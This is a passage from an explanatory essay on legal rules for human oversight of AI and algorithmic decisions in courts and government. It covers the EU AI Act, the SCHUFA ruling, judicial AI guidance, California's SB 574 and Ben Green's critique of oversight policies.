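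The classification depends on what the provider intended. A research tool sold to courts fits the description well, but a general chatbot that a judge chooses to use fits it less clearly, even though such chatbots have produced fabricated citations. The Act also exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work and don't materially influence the decision, unless they profile people. A provider could argue that its tool only does preparatory work for a judge, but that argument looks weak if the judge adopts the tool's summary of the law.

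These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, systems that Annex III lists as high-risk because of their use must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to courts and benefits offices.

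### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which generally include the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision.

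The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since an office could have an employee approve every output and claim that a human had decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

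The court held that the score itself was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and it accepted the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It also reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

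As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the court took its account of lenders' heavy use of the score from the German court. That account describes how often banks refuse people with low scores, which measures agreement with the score rather than reliance on it. When the score is the main evidence a bank looks at, near-total agreement is still a reasonable sign of reliance. It would be weaker evidence of reliance by a judge, who has also read a police report and heard two lawyers.

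The ruling's reach into government is less certain. The court was concerned with scores that one organisation passes to another, whereas an agency that calculates its own scores can't claim that somebody else holds the explanation. But the idea that a score can decide a case before anyone signs could apply to agencies too, particularly where caseworkers almost never depart from the score. Criminal courts mostly fall under a separate EU directive, which has a similar restriction on purely automated decisions. Judges who saw the bail recommendations in Dane County rejected so many of the harsher ones that it would be hard to say the formula had decided.

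The ruling gives offices a reason to ensure that their reviewers sometimes disagree with the system. This could improve review or just produce a few token overrides. Where an exception allows an automated decision, a main safeguard is again human review, and the reviewer may well see the same score.

### Rules for judges

In a judgment of 11 April 2025, Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah addressed judges' use of chatbots on behalf of a two-judge bench of Pakistan's Supreme Court. He welcomed AI for research, drafting and organising case files, partly because of the country's backlog, and praised JudgeGPT. 24NewsHD's *Artificial intelligence can’t substitute judge’s decision-making* quotes him as saying that "delegating core adjudicative functions to AI" would be a dereliction of duty and amount to misconduct. The court also recommended that two national judicial bodies consider drawing up guidelines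 on permissible uses, according to Dawn's *AI platforms such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek can enhance judicial efficiency* (2025).

This rule is strong, but its boundary is unclear. A judge who asks JudgeGPT whether to grant bail and copies the answer has surely crossed it. But the judgment also approves of using AI to identify the key legal questions in a case, and how those questions are framed has a good deal of influence over the answer. Whether the delegation in the JudgeGPT trial was misconduct depends on what the judges did with the replies, which the chat logs don't show.

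Senior judges in England and Wales issued guidance on AI in December 2023 and revised it in October 2025. It makes judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name. It allows AI for tasks such as summarising text, but advises against using it for legal analysis or to find new information that the judge can't verify independently. It is less restrictive about using a chatbot as a reminder of material the judge would recognise as correct. This is consistent with evidence that expertise helps when people have their own answer to compare with the machine's. Judges don't generally have to disclose their preparatory work, so a litigant may never learn that the judge used a chatbot.

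The National Center for State Courts, which advises courts in the United States, sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, as the R Street Institute, a think tank, describes:

| Level | Examples | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Drafting emails, summarising meeting notes | Supervises |
| Moderate | Legal research, drafting opinions | Actively checks accuracy |
| High | Pretrial risk assessment, sentencing recommendations | Reviews the output and makes the final decision |
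| Unacceptable | Automated decisions about incarceration, family relations or health | Doesn't use AI |

These levels are based on the stakes for people's rights, not on how easily the advice misleads a judge. Drafting an opinion counts as moderate, though a written draft may be harder to resist than a risk score, which counts as high. The two federal rulings that judges withdrew in 2025 involved moderate-level tasks. At the high level, the safeguard is a human who reviews the advice and decides, but the categories don't specify how to avoid overreliance.

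American courts disagree about whether lawyers should have to disclose their use of AI. R Street reports that the federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a disclosure on the first page of any filing prepared with AI, while New York's court system discourages such requirements. R Street prefers few new rules, because lawyers already have to be accurate and a patchwork of extra duties could cancel out the time AI saves.

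### California's SB 574

California has put some of these duties into a statute, SB 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state Senate first passed the bill 39 to 0 in January 2026, according to Law360's *Bill Regulating Attorney AI Use Passes California Senate* (2026). The Assembly passed an amended version 75 to 0 on 31 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the same day.

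As enacted, *SB 574* (GovBuddy) forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI. Lawyers who use it must take reasonable steps to check its output and correct errors, and must disclose its use to the court in documents they submit. A lawyer responsible for a court filing must also have personally verified every citation in it, whatever the source, a rule that would have covered the fictitious precedent Roxanne Chung Bonar found on Reddit.

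The June version of the bill required lawyers to have "personally read and verified" each citation, but the final version requires only that they have verified it. A hurried lawyer might think this means checking that a case exists. That check would not have been enough for Bonar's other precedent, which existed but had nothing to do with dogs. Courts may well interpret the duty more strictly. They can impose sanctions for violations, but an opponent seeking sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing.

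Arbitrators, the private decision-makers whom parties use instead of a court, may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) describes a Quebec case in which a court annulled an award because the arbitrator had improperly delegated the decision to AI. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) points out that the line between assistance and delegation is still unsettled. For example, an arbitrator who asks a chatbot to list the weaknesses of each side's case has arguably delegated part of the process, even if she then decides the case herself.

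Most of this does not apply to judges. The enacted law does not bar them from delegating decisions, although R Street describes the Senate's bill as doing so. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), the June version would have made judges disclose whether they or their staff had relied on generative AI to research or draft a ruling. Legislators replaced this requirement with an instruction to the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit its existing standard for judges. They first planned a review every two years, but the final text sets no interval. It also sets no deadline or required content, according to Mondaq's *California SB 574 Would Bar Attorneys From Delegating The Practice Of Law*.

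The existing standard advises judges to take reasonable steps to verify AI output, including in material prepared by staff, and to consider disclosing AI use in content for the public. Los Angeles County's trial court is testing an AI clerk for judges, built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. From January, lawyers there will have to tell the judge if a brief was prepared with AI, but no statute will require judges to disclose AI use in their rulings to the lawyers. Such disclosure would at least give the losing side a reason to check a ruling's sources.

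### Can reviewers do what the rules assume?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require that human involvement be meaningful. All of them depend on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't do this reliably.

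Green also argues that when human oversight doesn't work, rules requiring it can give a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. Suppose officials want to buy a risk model that is often wrong about people with irregular incomes. Critics object, and the officials reply that a caseworker will review every result. That promise makes the purchase acceptable, so nobody fixes the model or asks whether it should be used at all. When the model harms a family, the vendor can say it only sold advice, and the agency can blame the caseworker who approved the result, even though she had little chance of finding the fault.

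Other researchers share the worry about false security. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter of Germany's ZEW research institute complains that "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." Working conditions add to the problem. Green, quoted in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), notes that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review.

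Judges often override risk scores, which counts against the idea that reviewers approve whatever they see. Green's argument doesn't depend on that idea, though, because oversight requires people to override scores in the right cases. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges' overrides made the results worse, which supports him. But the Dane County judge had fairly good reason to reject the formula's harsher advice. So people can sometimes provide the oversight that the rules assume, but a law goes too far if it takes that oversight for granted everywhere.

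Review also gives people someone to appeal to, who can hear facts the system never recorded and has to answer for the result. A mother whose payslips are in a flooded basement can explain this to a caseworker, even if the formula has no input for it. This is a good reason to keep a human reviewer even if she finds few of the system's mistakes unprompted. However, appeals help only people who know they can appeal and manage to do so, and they may leave the system unchanged. Australian tribunal members rejected debts based on income averaging in individual cases, while the department kept sending such debts to everyone else.

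Green's account of blame should also be compared with what would happen if the law required no oversight. Some agencies would then remove the reviewer to save money, as the Robodebt scheme largely did. Even a weak rule may be better than none if it keeps in place a person who can object.

### Making agencies prove it first

Green proposes to move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

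For decisions with a factual answer, such as whether a family's income was below a limit, an agency could get the evidence from a trial on old files. Suppose it gives its caseworkers 200 files, 20 of them with wrong advice from the system. If they catch six of the 20, the agency can't honestly describe review as a strong safeguard, but the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in eight to just over half. If they caught 30 of 100 errors in 1,000 files, the range would narrow to between about 21 and 40 percent. At half an hour a file, the larger trial would take 500 hours, which is little for a national benefits system but a lot for a county court.

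Adding more errors to the files would save the agency time, but if every third file contains a mistake, caseworkers will probably be more alert than in an ordinary week, and the trial would overstate how well the system works. They may also try harder because they know it is a test. The agency would learn more if it repeated the trial after a year, planting errors in the normal workload and catching them before they affected anyone.

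Oversight is harder to test in sentencing and policy because there is no known correct answer to check the whole decision against. A court could still test how well judges catch factual errors, but it couldn't prove that oversight leads to just sentences. A strict version of Green's test might therefore keep AI advice out of such decisions entirely, which some people would welcome. Others would object that unaided judges don't have to pass any comparable test, even where their decisions vary widely or are worse than a formula's.

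Democratic approval does not guarantee sound decisions either. The Dutch parliament passed the harsh benefits law, and South Africa's Cabinet approved a policy with invented sources. But Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt without seeing the legal advice against it, and a public justification would have let outsiders ask whether averaging was lawful before the first letter went out. The AI Act does part of what Green wants, since it requires providers and offices to prepare for oversight before a system is in use. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. If those standards also required tests with real reviewers and realistic caseloads, Article 14 would come much closer to requiring proof that oversight works.
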